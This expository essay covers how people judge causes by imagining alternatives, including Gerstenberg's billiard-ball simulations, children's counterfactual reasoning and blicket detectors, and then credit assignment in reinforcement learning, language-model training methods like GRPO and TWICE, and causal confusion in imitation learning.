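The psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues developed the counterfactual simulation model to describe this comparison. Its standard case is a short film, seen from above, in which balls A and B collide and B then rolls through a gate. To say whether A caused B to go through, the model follows four steps:

1. Represent the scene, including the walls, the gate, the paths of both balls and the physics by which balls move and bounce.
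2. Remove A and leave everything else as it was.
3. Run the physics forward. From the moment when the balls would have collided, keep adding small random changes to B's direction, because a viewer can't be sure exactly where B would have gone.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often the outcome differs from the actual one.

Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, gives an example in which B misses the gate in three of four runs. The model is then 75% certain that A caused B to go through. In symbols, the certainty is

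P(e′ ≠ e | S, remove(A))

where S is everything that happened in the film, e is the actual outcome and e′ is the outcome of a run without A.

Removing A is an imagined intervention in Woodward's sense. B still arrives at the same speed and angle, and the model needs no explanation for A's absence, so it never backtracks.

The random changes matter because people's answers come in degrees. Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, asked people how likely B was to have gone through the gate without A, and chose the amount of noise that made the model best fit their answers. In one close case, B went through in 572 of 1,000 simulated runs. The model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with people's average answers when noise was included, but at only 0.86 without it, because each prediction could then only be yes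 or no.

### Identical collisions with different alternatives

In their first study, Gerstenberg and colleagues showed 18 films to two groups of 41 people. One group judged whether B would have gone through the gate if A hadn't been there. The other judged whether A had caused B to go through or prevented it from doing so. The average causal and counterfactual ratings correlated at 0.96 across the films. When B went through, the more the first group thought B would have missed without A, the more the second group said A was a cause.

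But the balls moved differently in each film, so people might have based their causal ratings on some feature of the actual collision. A second experiment, with 82 people, ruled this out by using pairs of films in which the balls' movements were the same in both films. In one pair, A knocked B away from the gate. A brick would have blocked B anyway in one film, but was out of the way in the other. People said that A had prevented B from going through when the brick was out of the way, but not when it would have blocked B.

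In other pairs of films, even the objects on the screen stayed in the same places. The experimenters told people about a teleport that would carry B from one spot to another when it was on. If A hadn't hit B, B would have reached the gate through the teleport when it was on and missed when it was off. A knocked B through the gate in both films, but people gave A a much higher causal rating when the teleport was off. Theories based only on how the balls moved and touched can't explain this difference.

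People's causal and counterfactual ratings correlated at 0.99 when they answered the counterfactual questions first and at 0.92 when they judged causes first. People who judged causes first also gave A somewhat more credit in some films where B would have gone through anyway. They may have been less sure what would have happened, because they had not yet seen the replays without A that followed each counterfactual question. Or they may have given A some credit just for hitting B. Either way, the 0.92 correlation better reflects how people judge causes when nobody has prompted them to think about alternatives.

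### Looking where the ball would have gone

Ratings can't show what people think about while they watch, so Gerstenberg and colleagues recorded eye movements in a study published in 2017. Thirty people watched the 18 films from the first study, each film twice. Ten judged whether B would have gone through the gate without A. Ten judged whether A had caused or prevented the outcome, with no mention of alternatives in their instructions. The last ten judged only where B ended up, for instance whether it went through the middle of the gate.

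Among people asked the counterfactual question, 22% of rapid eye movements before the collision landed near the path that B would have taken without A. The share was 23% for those asked the causal question and 6% for those asked about the outcome. In a separate analysis that followed people's gaze until B reached the gate or a wall, those judging causes looked along this path more when it was hard to tell whether B would have gone in. Among these ten people, those who looked there more gave ratings that the model predicted better, with a correlation of 0.79, though ten is a small number for such a comparison.

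But before the collision, B's path without A is still a possible future. Krasich, O'Neill and De Brigard (2022), in *Eye-tracking mental simulation during retrospective causal reasoning*, point out that viewers may just have been anticipating where a moving object would go. Gerstenberg and colleagues accept that these looks are, strictly speaking, about a hypothetical future. They reply that people could answer the causal question only after the outcome, and that looking ahead gave them the alternative they would need for comparison. Ordinary anticipation is also an unlikely explanation because the group asked about the outcome watched the same moving balls and seldom looked along the path.

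Krasich and colleagues avoided the problem by recording people's eye movements after the event, when the screen was blank. Their 41 participants played a game as either the shooter or the goalkeeper, chose to move left or right, and watched a film of the result. A prompt then told them to picture what had happened ("Remember"), what would have happened if they had moved the other way ("What if?"), or how their move had caused the result ("Cause"). The alternative lay on the other side of the screen from the actual event, so the researchers could tell the two apart.

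Compared with when they were remembering, shooters who were thinking about causes looked more at where things would have gone and about as much at where things had actually gone, so they seem to have pictured both. Goalkeepers did not look significantly more at the alternative. Krasich and colleagues suspect that the study was too small to detect an increase, because the regions involved were smaller for goalkeepers and people's eye movements varied widely.

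In *Looking at Mental Images*, Krasich, O'Neill and De Brigard (2024) conclude from a game of this kind that people picture alternatives when they judge the causes of remembered events. The 2022 results support this for shooters. But the experimenters had encouraged everyone to form mental images, and the same people answered "What if?" questions on other trials. So the study shows that people can use imagined alternatives to think about causes, but not how often they do so in ordinary life.

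### Causes as transfers of force

Process theories explain causation without considering what would have happened otherwise. On these theories, one event causes another if a continuous physical process carries something, such as force or momentum, from the first to the second. Suppose Suzy's and Billy's stones hit a bottle at the same instant, and either stone would have broken it alone. The breaking then didn't depend on either throw alone, yet most people would say that both throws caused it. Process theories imply the same, because both stones passed force to the glass.

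In 2007, the psychologist Phillip Wolff proposed the force dynamics model, a process theory of causal judgment. It describes an event by the forces of an agent and a patient, and by whether the patient reaches some end state. In this model, fans (the agent) "cause" a toy boat (the patient) to hit a cone in a pool if the boat was heading away from the cone and their force overcame its own. They "enable" the boat to hit the cone if it was already heading there and they blew from behind. In several experiments, people's choices among such words matched the model's predictions.

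Earlier evidence was mixed. In 1982 Thomas Shultz reported a large series of experiments with children and adults from different cultures. Their judgments depended strongly on whether a plausible mechanism linked the cause to the effect, and hardly at all on cues such as timing. But in 2009 Winston Chang found that mechanism mattered less than what would have happened otherwise. In these experiments, a toy train knocked down a house of cards after a person either pushed the train or opened a gate that would have stopped it. Participants rated the two actions as equally causal, but gave lower ratings when a second train would have knocked the cards down anyway.

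Wolff and colleagues later added "virtual forces" to the theory to deal with omissions, such as a gardener's failure to water a plant. These forces would have acted if something had been different, so the theory now includes an alternative to what happened. Wolff still holds that people don't need alternatives to judge simple collisions. The pairs of films with the brick and the teleport are evidence against that, at least when the question is whether a ball went through a gate.

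A better case for process theories comes from causes that people seem to see directly. In 1946 the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte described how, when one object reaches another and the second moves off at once, viewers immediately have the impression that the first made it move, seemingly without imagining anything. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that viewers may still imagine an alternative, but with almost no effort, because a resting ball would obviously have stayed where it was. This is possible but hard to test, because people wouldn't notice such a quick and easy simulation.

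### Whether it happened and how it happened

Judgments about two arrangements of three balls don't fit the theory that people judge causes only by asking whether the outcome would have happened anyway. In a causal chain, a moving ball hits a resting ball in the middle, which hits the target and sends it through the gate. Without the middle ball, the moving ball would probably have hit the target itself, yet people give the middle ball a fair amount of responsibility. In double prevention, one ball knocks another out of the way before it can block the target. Without the first ball, the target would have missed the gate, yet on average people give that ball little responsibility. A process theory explains both results, because the middle ball in the chain passes force to the target, while the first ball in double prevention never touches it.

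Gerstenberg and colleagues reply that people use several contrasts at once:

- "Whether" removes the ball and checks whether the target still goes through the gate.
- "How" shifts the ball's starting position slightly and checks whether the target arrives at a different time or place. This is close to Lewis's later theory of causation as influence.
- "Sufficient" removes the other candidate causes and checks whether the ball would then have made the difference between the target going through and missing.

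They asked 41 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how responsible each of two balls was for the outcome in 32 films. A weighted sum of the three contrasts fitted the ratings best:

rating = 11 + D × (29 × whether + 25 × how + 32 × sufficient)

D is the probability that removing the ball would have changed anything about the target's arrival. It is 0.91 for the ball that clears the way, 0 for the ball that comes too late, and 1 for the other balls below. The last column gives the result of the formula.

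| Scene | Ball | Whether | How | Sufficient | Rating from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Moving ball | 1.00 | 1 | 0.67 | 86 |
| Causal chain | Middle ball | 0.34 | 1 | 0.00 | 46 |
| Double prevention | Ball that clears the way | 0.79 | 0 | 0.00 | 32 |
| Two balls hit the target, both needed | Either | 0.88 | 1 | 0.12 | 65 |
| Two balls hit the target, one would do | Either | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 68 |
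| One ball hits the target just before another would | Ball that hits it | 0.23 | 1 | 1.00 | 75 |
| One ball hits the target just before another would | Ball that comes too late | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 11 |

With "whether" alone, the model's predictions correlated at 0.61 with the average ratings. Adding "how" raised the correlation to 0.82, and adding "sufficient" raised it to 0.87. Gerstenberg and colleagues also tested a rival model based on ten features of the actual events, such as the balls' speeds and which ones touched, and it reached 0.77. Some people rated the ball that clears the way near zero and others rated it highly, as one would expect if the first group cared mainly about "how" and the second about "whether".

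Process theorists could fairly say that "how" restates their own theory, because in these films it applies to exactly the balls that pass force to the target, directly or through another ball. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether people imagine shifting a ball or just notice that it passed on its motion. The evidence that people imagine alternatives comes from the brick, the teleport and the eye movements, and all of it concerns removing a ball or choosing a different move.

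The model also has trouble with preemption, when one cause produces an effect just before another would have. People gave the ball that hit the target close to 100, while the formula gives it 75 because the target would have gone through anyway. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that when people imagine what would have happened, they may leave out idle causes but keep idle obstacles. This would explain why people seem to ignore the late ball but clearly took the brick into account, although neither did anything in the actual events. The researchers offer no independent evidence for this explanation.

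The contrasts also give a different account of causal words, in which something "enabled" an outcome if it made a difference to whether the outcome happened, and "caused" it if it also made a difference to how it happened. Either difference alone is enough for it to have "affected" the outcome. If fans blow a boat towards a cone it would have hit anyway, they only affect its hitting the cone, whereas in Wolff's model they enable it.

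### When "if only" and "because" come apart

In 1996 the psychologists David Mandel and Darrin Lehman found that when people imagine a better outcome, they often change something other than what they regard as the cause. Their participants read about a car accident. When asked how things could have turned out differently, people tended to change something the victim controlled, such as the route home, but when asked for the cause, they tended to blame the other driver. Mandel and Lehman concluded that people imagine alternatives mainly to find ways of preventing an outcome, but identify causes by what they know generally goes with such outcomes, as bad driving does with accidents.

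This is good evidence that the first alternative to come to mind needn't involve the cause. But the accident would also not have happened if the other driver had been more careful, so the cause people chose passes the counterfactual test too. Many causes of any accident pass this test, so people need some other way to choose which to mention. Gerstenberg and colleagues say that their model doesn't solve this problem, and their experiments avoid it by naming the balls to be judged. Other studies suggest that people prefer to mention abnormal causes. For example, people say that a struck match caused a forest fire and don't mention the oxygen. What is normal depends on what usually happens, so people's experience of regularities seems to influence which causes they mention, even when the question is about a single event.

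Judgments about people also depend on their intentions. In other films that Gerstenberg describes, a red figure tries to reach a star in time, and a blue figure, the only one that can move blocks, helps or hinders. People held blue highly responsible for red's success when blue cleared a path that red needed, but much less responsible when blue did the same thing and red had another way through. This repeats the result with the brick. But people also held blue responsible for red's failure when a block already in the way would have stopped red anyway, because blue had tried to hinder red. Judgments of responsibility in such cases include disapproval of what someone meant to do, so they are an imperfect measure of what people think caused the outcome.

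### What viewers already know

The participants in the billiard-ball experiments had watched objects roll and bounce all their lives. Gerstenberg and colleagues describe their model as one of causal judgment, not causal learning. It assumes that the viewer already has a roughly correct causal model and explains how the viewer applies it to one event. A high correlation between causal and counterfactual ratings therefore can't show that people learn what causes what by imagining alternatives.

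People had never used a teleport, but they could work out what would have happened without A by applying a new rule that they had learned beforehand. The experiment also gave them feedback that people never get outside a laboratory. Because a computer generated the films, the experimenters could run a scene again without A and show people whether they had been right.

The films also showed temporal order. Viewers saw A reach B before B changed direction, and they started the imagined scene from that moment. Nothing else in view could have deflected B, so viewers didn't have to consider a hidden common cause.

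### Learning from toy machines

Young children lack much of this knowledge, so experiments with them are a better test of whether people need to imagine alternatives in order to learn causes. Around 2000, Alison Gopnik, David Sobel and colleagues introduced the "blicket detector", a box that lights up or plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. In one version, block A sets off the machine by itself, block B does nothing by itself, and the two together set it off twice, so the machine goes off two of the three times B is on it. Children as young as two still tended to say that A was a blicket and B wasn't. Three- and four-year-olds could also use what they had seen to make the machine stop.

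The children in these tests took account of what else was on the machine, so they did more than link a block to whatever came next. The Rescorla–Wagner rule can do this too, but it has more trouble with a result that Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum and Gopnik reported in 2004. Children saw A and B set off the machine together, and then saw A set it off alone. Most four-year-olds then doubted that B was a blicket, even though B was absent from the second demonstration. In its simple form, the rule changes the strength only of cues that are present, so it leaves B's strength unchanged.

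Children can also learn from someone else's intervention. In 2004 Gopnik and colleagues described an experiment in which two puppets moved up and down together, so neither timing nor contingency showed which one moved the other. The experimenter then moved the first puppet by hand, and the second stayed still. Since moving the first had not moved the second, most four-year-olds concluded that the second usually made the first move.

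Children doing these tasks don't have to say what would have happened on an earlier occasion. They can solve the tasks by comparing events that actually happened.

### Muddy shoes

In 1996, Paul Harris, Tim German and Patrick Mills told three- to five-year-olds stories, including one in which Carol walks across a clean floor in muddy shoes and makes it dirty. Even three-year-olds could say that the floor would be clean if she had taken her shoes off. Children seemed able to reason counterfactually almost as early as they could reason about causes.

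Eva Rafetseder and colleagues objected that a child could get this right by knowing that clean feet leave clean floors, without thinking about what had happened to Carol. In 2013 they added a second character, Max, who also walks across the floor in muddy shoes. If Carol had taken hers off, the floor would still be dirty. To see this, a child has to imagine Carol's shoes off but Max's still on. Most young children said that the floor would be clean, and children didn't answer as adults do until about the age of 12.

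Later researchers suspected that the stories were the problem, because a child may think that if Carol had taken her shoes off, Max would have too. In 2018, Teresa McCormack and colleagues replaced the story with two ramps. A disc rolled down each ramp towards a toy pig, and either disc could knock it over. Between the ages of six and seven, children did better than chance when asked what would have happened without one of the discs.

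Nyhout and Ganea (2019), in *Mature counterfactual reasoning in 4- and 5-year-olds*, used a blicket detector to make the causes even simpler. Children first saw each of four blocks placed on the box by itself, and learned which two switched on its light. They then saw two blocks placed on it together, and the experimenter asked whether the light would still be on if one of them had not been placed there. When both blocks were active, the right answer was yes, but a child who thought only about the missing block would say no.

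The first experiment tested 96 children. The five-year-olds got nearly everything right, and the four-year-olds did clearly better than chance. The three-year-olds did no better than chance once Nyhout and Ganea gave a score of zero to the 13 of 32 who had answered every question the same way. Before that change, the group had seemed to do better than chance on most questions. Four- and five-year-olds also succeeded in two further experiments, one with more complicated wording and one with a delay between the two blocks.

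So the age at which children pass depends heavily on how well they understand the causes in the question. There is an easier way to pass Nyhout and Ganea's task, though. The film stopped with both blocks on the box, so a child could have imagined taking one off now, without thinking about the past. The child would still have to keep the second block in place in the imagined scene, which Rafetseder's youngest children seemed unable to do with Max's shoes.

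Rose, Zhang and colleagues, in *Dropping things*, tried to block the easier route and to avoid difficult sentences such as "What would have happened if ...?". A character called Granny drops two things, and two friends catch them. She has one thank-you sticker, and the child says who should get it. The researchers tested 480 children in three versions:

| What Granny drops | What the child could do instead of looking back | Age at which children beat chance |
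|---|---|---|
| An egg and a basketball | Choose whoever caught the nicer thing | 3.95 years |
| Two basketballs, one above a carton of eggs | Predict the damage before she drops them | 4.71 years |
| Two basketballs, with the eggs out of view until after the catch | Neither of these | 5.02 years |

In the third version, children can't know which catch matters until both are over. They then have to work out, for each ball, what would have happened if nobody had caught it. Five-year-olds beat chance, but children came close to adult performance only at about seven. The researchers excluded another 257 children who failed a warm-up question about who was standing where, and many of these were three-year-olds in the first experiment. The children who remained may have been unusually attentive for their age, so typical children may pass a little later.

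### Causes before counterfactuals

Two-year-olds can identify blickets, but children don't pass strict tests of counterfactual reasoning until four or five at the earliest. If judging causes requires imagining alternatives, it's hard to explain how younger children do it. In a 2017 interview, *Eye-Tracking Uncovers Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying High Level Human Judgments*, Gerstenberg said that if his model is correct, the late development of counterfactual thinking is "puzzling". He suggested that children may simulate alternatives well before they can answer questions about them.

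In 2021 Jonathan Kominsky, Gerstenberg and colleagues showed children collisions between balls. Children aged five to ten could predict where a ball would go, but had trouble with yes-or-no questions about where it would have gone. When four- to six-year-olds could instead choose among several possible outcomes, their choices suggested that they were imagining alternatives, though often not the ones adults would consider. They may have found it easier to imagine an alternative than to know what to change and what to keep the same.

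Gerstenberg's suggestion may not be needed for the toy machines, though. "Blickets make the machine go" is a general claim, and a child can learn it from what happens with and without each block. His model deals with claims about particular events and assumes the general knowledge is already there. On this reading, children learn causes first because they need to know what blickets do before they can work out what the machine would have done without one.

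The puzzle remains for singular claims. A three-year-old who says that Carol's shoes made the floor dirty may only need to have seen the mud come off them, as a process theory would allow. The films with the brick could test this. If three-year-olds say that A stopped B from going through the gate even when the brick would have blocked B anyway, they are probably judging by the collision alone. If they take the brick into account, as adults do, they are already using an alternative that they can't yet describe.

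## Reinforcement learning systems and the assignment of credit

When an artificial agent acts in a simulated world, a programmer can often restart the simulation from a saved point, change one action and see what follows. Nobody can rerun a real afternoon this way to find out whether a floor would have stayed clean without Carol's muddy shoes. In a simulation, we can therefore compare the credit an agent gives each of its actions with what that action really contributed.

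In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and sometimes receives a reward, a number that measures success. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training raises the probability of actions that seem to have contributed to reward. A reward may come after hundreds of actions, most of them irrelevant to it. Working out which actions contributed is the credit assignment problem, which the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described in 1961.

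### Credit by recency

One of the oldest methods gives more credit to more recent actions. Each action leaves an eligibility trace, a number that starts at 1 and shrinks by a fixed factor at every later step. When a reward comes, the agent credits each action in proportion to its remaining trace. ANCCR, the model of dopamine in which learning works backward from rewards, uses a similar fading trace.

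Suppose an agent picks up a key, and ten steps later a door opens because the agent has the key. The agent receives a reward of 1 when the door opens. One step earlier, it happens to hop. If traces shrink to 0.9 of their value at each step, picking up the key gets credit of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, while the hop gets 0.9.

| Action | Steps before the door opens | Credit by recency | Reward lost in a replay without the action |
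|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key | 10 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Hopping | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |

Giving some credit to every event before a reward, and the most to the last one, is a version of the post hoc fallacy. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) accept that time is a reasonable proxy for causation, but think an agent could learn a better one.

### Subtracting a baseline

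These credits come from one episode, but agents learn from many. Suppose the agent picks up the key in half of its episodes and, independently, hops in half of them. When it has the key, hopping and standing still each receive a credit of 0.9, because the door opens either way. Training can make one action more probable only by making its alternatives less probable, so equal credit for both leaves their probabilities unchanged on average. Picking up the key receives 0.35 and leaving it receives nothing, so the agent learns to pick it up.

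Averages take time to emerge, though. If the agent happened to hop in its first three successful episodes, it would start to hop more, as Skinner thought his pigeons had done. Most current methods reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline, which gives the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the reward the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the average of that reward over the actions it might take there. One step before the door, with the key in hand, both are 0.9, so the hop's advantage, Q − V, is zero and it gets no credit, even in a single episode. Before the agent reaches the key, V is 0.175. Picking up the key has an advantage of +0.175, and leaving it has an advantage of −0.175.

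Methods that combine eligibility traces with the temporal-difference rule reach a similar result because they multiply each trace by the prediction error rather than the reward. Once the agent has learned that the door opens whenever it has the key, the opening produces no prediction error, so the hop gets no credit.

A method that starts from recency therefore ends up comparing each action with its alternatives. The comparison is also a fairly good experiment, because the agent picks its action at random with probabilities that depend only on the situation. Within each situation, nothing else can influence both the choice and the reward. An agent that can't observe whether it has the key will have a less accurate baseline of 0.45. Its hops then get +0.45 in successful episodes and −0.45 in the others, which cancel out only over many episodes.

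However, a baseline doesn't undo the shrinking. If the door were 100 steps away, the key's share would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Without shrinking, the key would keep its full effect, but every unrelated reward in those 100 steps would add noise to its credit.

### Credit within a team

When several agents share one reward, recency can't separate them at all, because they act at the same time. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced a method called COMA, which gives each agent its own baseline:

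credit of agent i = Q(all actions) − Σ π(a) × Q(a, the others' actions unchanged)

The sum runs over every action a that agent i might have taken, and π(a) is the probability of that action. Suppose a team earns 1 if two robots both push a crate, while a third spins in place. The first robot pushes half the time. When the second pushes, the team earns 1 if the first also pushes and 0 if it doesn't, so the first robot's baseline is 0.5 and its credit for pushing is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. When both push, the team earns 1 whatever the third robot does, so the third robot's baseline is 1 and its credit is 0.

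*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the idea to "difference rewards", which compare the team's reward with what the team would have earned without the agent. In small battles in the computer game StarCraft, COMA learned faster and ended up playing better than similar methods. It gets Q from a single network, the critic, which has learned to predict the team's reward from everybody's actions. Because COMA relies on the critic instead of replaying the battle, its comparisons with alternative actions are only as accurate as those predictions. Such a critic becomes harder to train as the team grows.

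### Working backwards from the reward

Harutyunyan and colleagues instead ask how likely it is that the agent had picked up the key, given that the door opened. They divide this probability by the usual probability of the action and subtract 1. In our example, the agent had the key every time the door opened but picks it up in only half of all episodes, which gives 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. It hopped in half of the episodes in which the door opened and hops in half of all episodes, which gives 0.5/0.5 − 1 = 0. The number of steps between the action and the door opening doesn't affect the result. Leaving the key gives −1, so the agent also learns about an action it didn't take.

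By Bayes' rule, the first part of this sum equals the probability of the outcome after the action divided by the outcome's overall probability, so looking backwards from the outcome gives the same comparison as looking forwards from the action.

*Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) identified a serious fault in how the method defines an outcome. The method estimates how much an action contributed to reaching a later state, and credits the action with any reward found there. Suppose that apples lie between the key and the door, and each earns a small reward. An agent that eats an apple while carrying the key is in a different state from one that eats an apple without it. Picking up the key is necessary for the first state, so it gets credit for the apple. In episodes without the key, picking it up gets blame of the same size. The credit and blame cancel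 on average, but they add noise that obscures the signal from the door.

Their own method, contribution analysis (COCOA), replaces the state with the reward:

w(s, a, u) = P(u | s, a) / P(u | s) − 1

where u is a rewarding outcome, such as "ate an apple" or "opened the door". Apples are equally common with and without the key, so for apples w is zero. For the door it is 1, as before.

Meulemans and colleagues tested the methods on a track with 100 steps between key and door. When they supplied exact values of w, COCOA learned to fetch the key almost at once, but the earlier hindsight method did barely better than REINFORCE, a basic method that credits each action with all the reward that follows it. COCOA still performed best when neural networks had to learn w. Its performance stayed fairly stable as the track grew longer, while every other method's performance fell.

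This method needs an extra network that guesses past actions from later rewards. What this network must learn changes whenever the policy changes, it learns only from the agent's recent behaviour, and its errors bias the credit. One version, which identifies outcomes by the size of the reward, did worse when an apple was worth as much as the treasure behind the door. A version that learned to recognise the objects themselves handled this case. All these tests used small artificial worlds, so they are better evidence that the analysis of the fault is right than that the repair works at scale.

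COCOA still measures the average effect of an action. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) comes closer to a counterfactual about one episode by letting the baseline use information from later in that episode. If the apples on the track turn out to be unusually good, the baseline rises to match, and picking up the key gets no credit for the luck. But the baseline must not use anything that reveals the action. If it included whether the door opened, it would predict the whole reward, and picking up the key would get no credit at all.

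Both approaches depend on a learned model to supply the alternative. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) describes an exact but less general test that only counts frequencies.

### Several answers to one question

Since about 2024, much of this work has moved to language models, which developers train by rewarding correct answers to math or programming problems. In a widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model answers the same question several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a right answer gets about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6.

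The contrast between answers is sound because all of them were randomly sampled from the same model for the same question. But GRPO makes no contrast within an answer, since it gives every token (a word or part of one) the same credit. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Policy Optimization*, point out that "Let me think" gets as much credit as the decisive line of arithmetic.

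This matters more as answers get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, reports that one model's answers to competition problems averaged about 23,000 tokens. In one test of agents that repair software, each attempt took about 64 rounds of action and 131,000 tokens. If an attempt fails, one bad command in the third round gets the same blame as dozens of good ones after it.

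Researchers have tried several finer contrasts. Khandoga and colleagues hide a stretch of the model's reasoning and measure how far the probability of the answer drops. This takes little compute, but it doesn't show what the model would have written in place of that stretch. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), from Meta, describes returning to an intermediate step and having the model continue from there several times. Training worked better when it returned to the step the model flagged as a likely error than when it returned to a random step, and better than with GRPO. For teams of language models, *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares the team's result with its result when one member is missing, much like the older difference rewards.

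### The same luck with a different decision

When an agent is rerun with a different action, chance also affects the steps that follow. Suppose an agent answers questions by searching an encyclopedia, and succeeds half the time whichever of two queries it tries first. If we run it once with each query, the results will differ half the time, and the query that happened to succeed will get credit it doesn't deserve.

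Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, remove most of this noise with a method called TWICE. It relies on a way of sampling in which the model gives every possible next token a score, adds a random number to each score, and picks the highest total. The search tool and the grader always respond in the same way to the same input, so the random numbers settle everything else. The method has four steps:

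1. Run the agent and keep the random numbers for each turn.
2. Go back to one turn and draw a different query.
3. Continue from there with the original random numbers for all later turns.
4. Subtract the new run's score from the original one.

If the new query hardly matters, the second run tends to repeat the first word for word, and the difference is zero. Reusing the old random numbers instead of drawing new ones reduced the share of decisions whose credit had the wrong sign from 21.7% to 6.9%. Surio and colleagues then trained a small language model with each method and averaged its scores on seven sets of questions.

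| Method | What it compares | Correct answers | Tokens generated, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Whole answers | 37.4% | 1.0 |
| GRPO with more sampling | Whole answers | 38.1% | 2.0 |
| VinePPO | New continuations from before and after a step | 40.8% | 3.2 |
| CRR | The actual run and one with another decision and new luck | 40.3% | 1.7 |
| TWICE | The actual run and one with another decision and the same luck | 42.7% | 1.7 |

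Doubling GRPO's sampling raised its score by less than a point, so the improvement comes from the kind of comparison and not just from more computation. But another method, which compares runs that branch from a shared beginning, reached 41.0% without generating extra tokens. Reusing the same random draws therefore adds a point or two over the best alternative.

TWICE seems to get round Holland's fundamental problem by showing both outcomes for the same run. It can do this because somebody recorded the random numbers and the rest of the world was a program. A sampler that turned random numbers into words by another rule could produce each word just as often and still give a different second run. So nobody could recover the alternative from the model's output alone, just as a drug trial can't show Alice's outcomes both with and without the drug. Surio and colleagues prove that reusing the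 recorded random numbers and drawing new ones give the same credit when averaged over many runs. For training, the counterfactual is a way to measure an average effect with less computation.

Outside such closed worlds, the record may not even show whether an action helped or harmed. Zhang proves this with an example that we can fill in as follows. An agent sometimes logs in to a website again before placing an order, and every order succeeds. It logs in again exactly when its session has expired, which happens half the time, but the record of its text doesn't show that. Perhaps orders fail in expired sessions unless the agent logs in again, so doing so saved half of them. Or perhaps orders in expired sessions succeed anyway, and logging in again during a live session would have cancelled the order. The average effect of logging in again is +0.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second, but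 the records are identical. To find out which is true, one would have to restore the website itself to its earlier state and try both actions, not just feed the same text back to the model.

### The brake light

An agent that learns by imitation gets no reward and makes no choices during training. It has only a record of what an expert saw and did. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from a camera inside a car. The view includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Because braking lasts for more than a moment, the light is already on for nearly all of it. The network learns to brake when the light is on, and on the road it fails to brake for pedestrians. The same network drives well when the dashboard is covered.

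The brake light regularly comes on before further braking, so a learner that relies on temporal order would identify the wrong cause. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard on the road as the common cause, because it made the driver brake a moment ago and keeps the driver braking now.

Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the mistake. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game that compared a network given the car's recent path with one that wasn't. The network given the path predicted the expert's actions better on recordings new to both networks, but when it drove, it averaged only 145 units of distance against the other's 269, and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The misleading pattern always held in the recordings because they came from the expert's driving, but it may not hold once the network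 drives and its own actions determine its next input.

Experiments can fix this problem. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden. They let it play with different subsets, recorded the total reward, and used regression to estimate which inputs helped. In two simple control tasks, the method found the right inputs after tens of episodes. In the video game Pong, where the experimenters had printed the previous action on the screen as a number, it kept the ball and the paddles as inputs and ignored the number.

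This repair worked less well when each input mixed relevant and irrelevant information, as raw camera images do. It also needs more than the original recordings, either a reward or an expert who can answer questions. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) notes that such repairs generally have this requirement. The problem also occurs outside copying. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reports that robots that inferred their goals from people's preferences between pairs of examples made similar mistakes on three tasks, even with large numbers of comparisons.

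### What robust agents must have learned

The imitating driver fails when conditions change because it misidentifies the causes. Conversely, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that copes with enough changes must have learned the causes. Their proof shows how to recover the causal model from the agent's decisions.

Suppose a sailor gains 1 by sailing on a calm day, loses 1 by sailing into a storm and gets 0 by staying ashore. A perfect sailor sails whenever the chance of a storm is below one half. We hide the instruments and announce that we'll force the air pressure low with probability q, and otherwise prevent any storm. If the sailor stops sailing once q passes 0.625, the chance of a storm at that point must be one half. So the sailor acts as though forcing the pressure low brings a storm with probability 0.5/0.625, or 0.8, the same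 as in the barometer example.

Now we announce that we'll force the needle low with probability q, and otherwise cause a storm. The sailor starts sailing once q passes about 0.66, and does exactly the same when we force the needle high. The sailor's decisions therefore treat the needle as making no difference. Repeating this for every variable recovers the whole causal graph and its probabilities. The theorem assumes that:

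- We know what the agent gains from each outcome.
- The agent's decision doesn't change the conditions that determine its payoff. Sailing doesn't affect the weather.
- The best decision depends on how likely those conditions are.
- The agent decides well after every "local" intervention on any of the variables, such as fixing or reversing its value, and after any random mixture of these, including ones that hide its observations. It knows which intervention is in force.

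The result holds for almost all environments, with exceptions such as exact cancellations. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered probabilities are slightly off, and weak causal links may not be recovered.

The theorem depends most on the fourth assumption. Nobody has tested a sailor or a machine on forced storms and reversed air pressure, and an agent that copes with a few familiar changes may need to know much less. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, adds that the theorem doesn't establish how the agent represents the causal model, or whether it represents one at all. Here, "has learned a causal model" means that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions.

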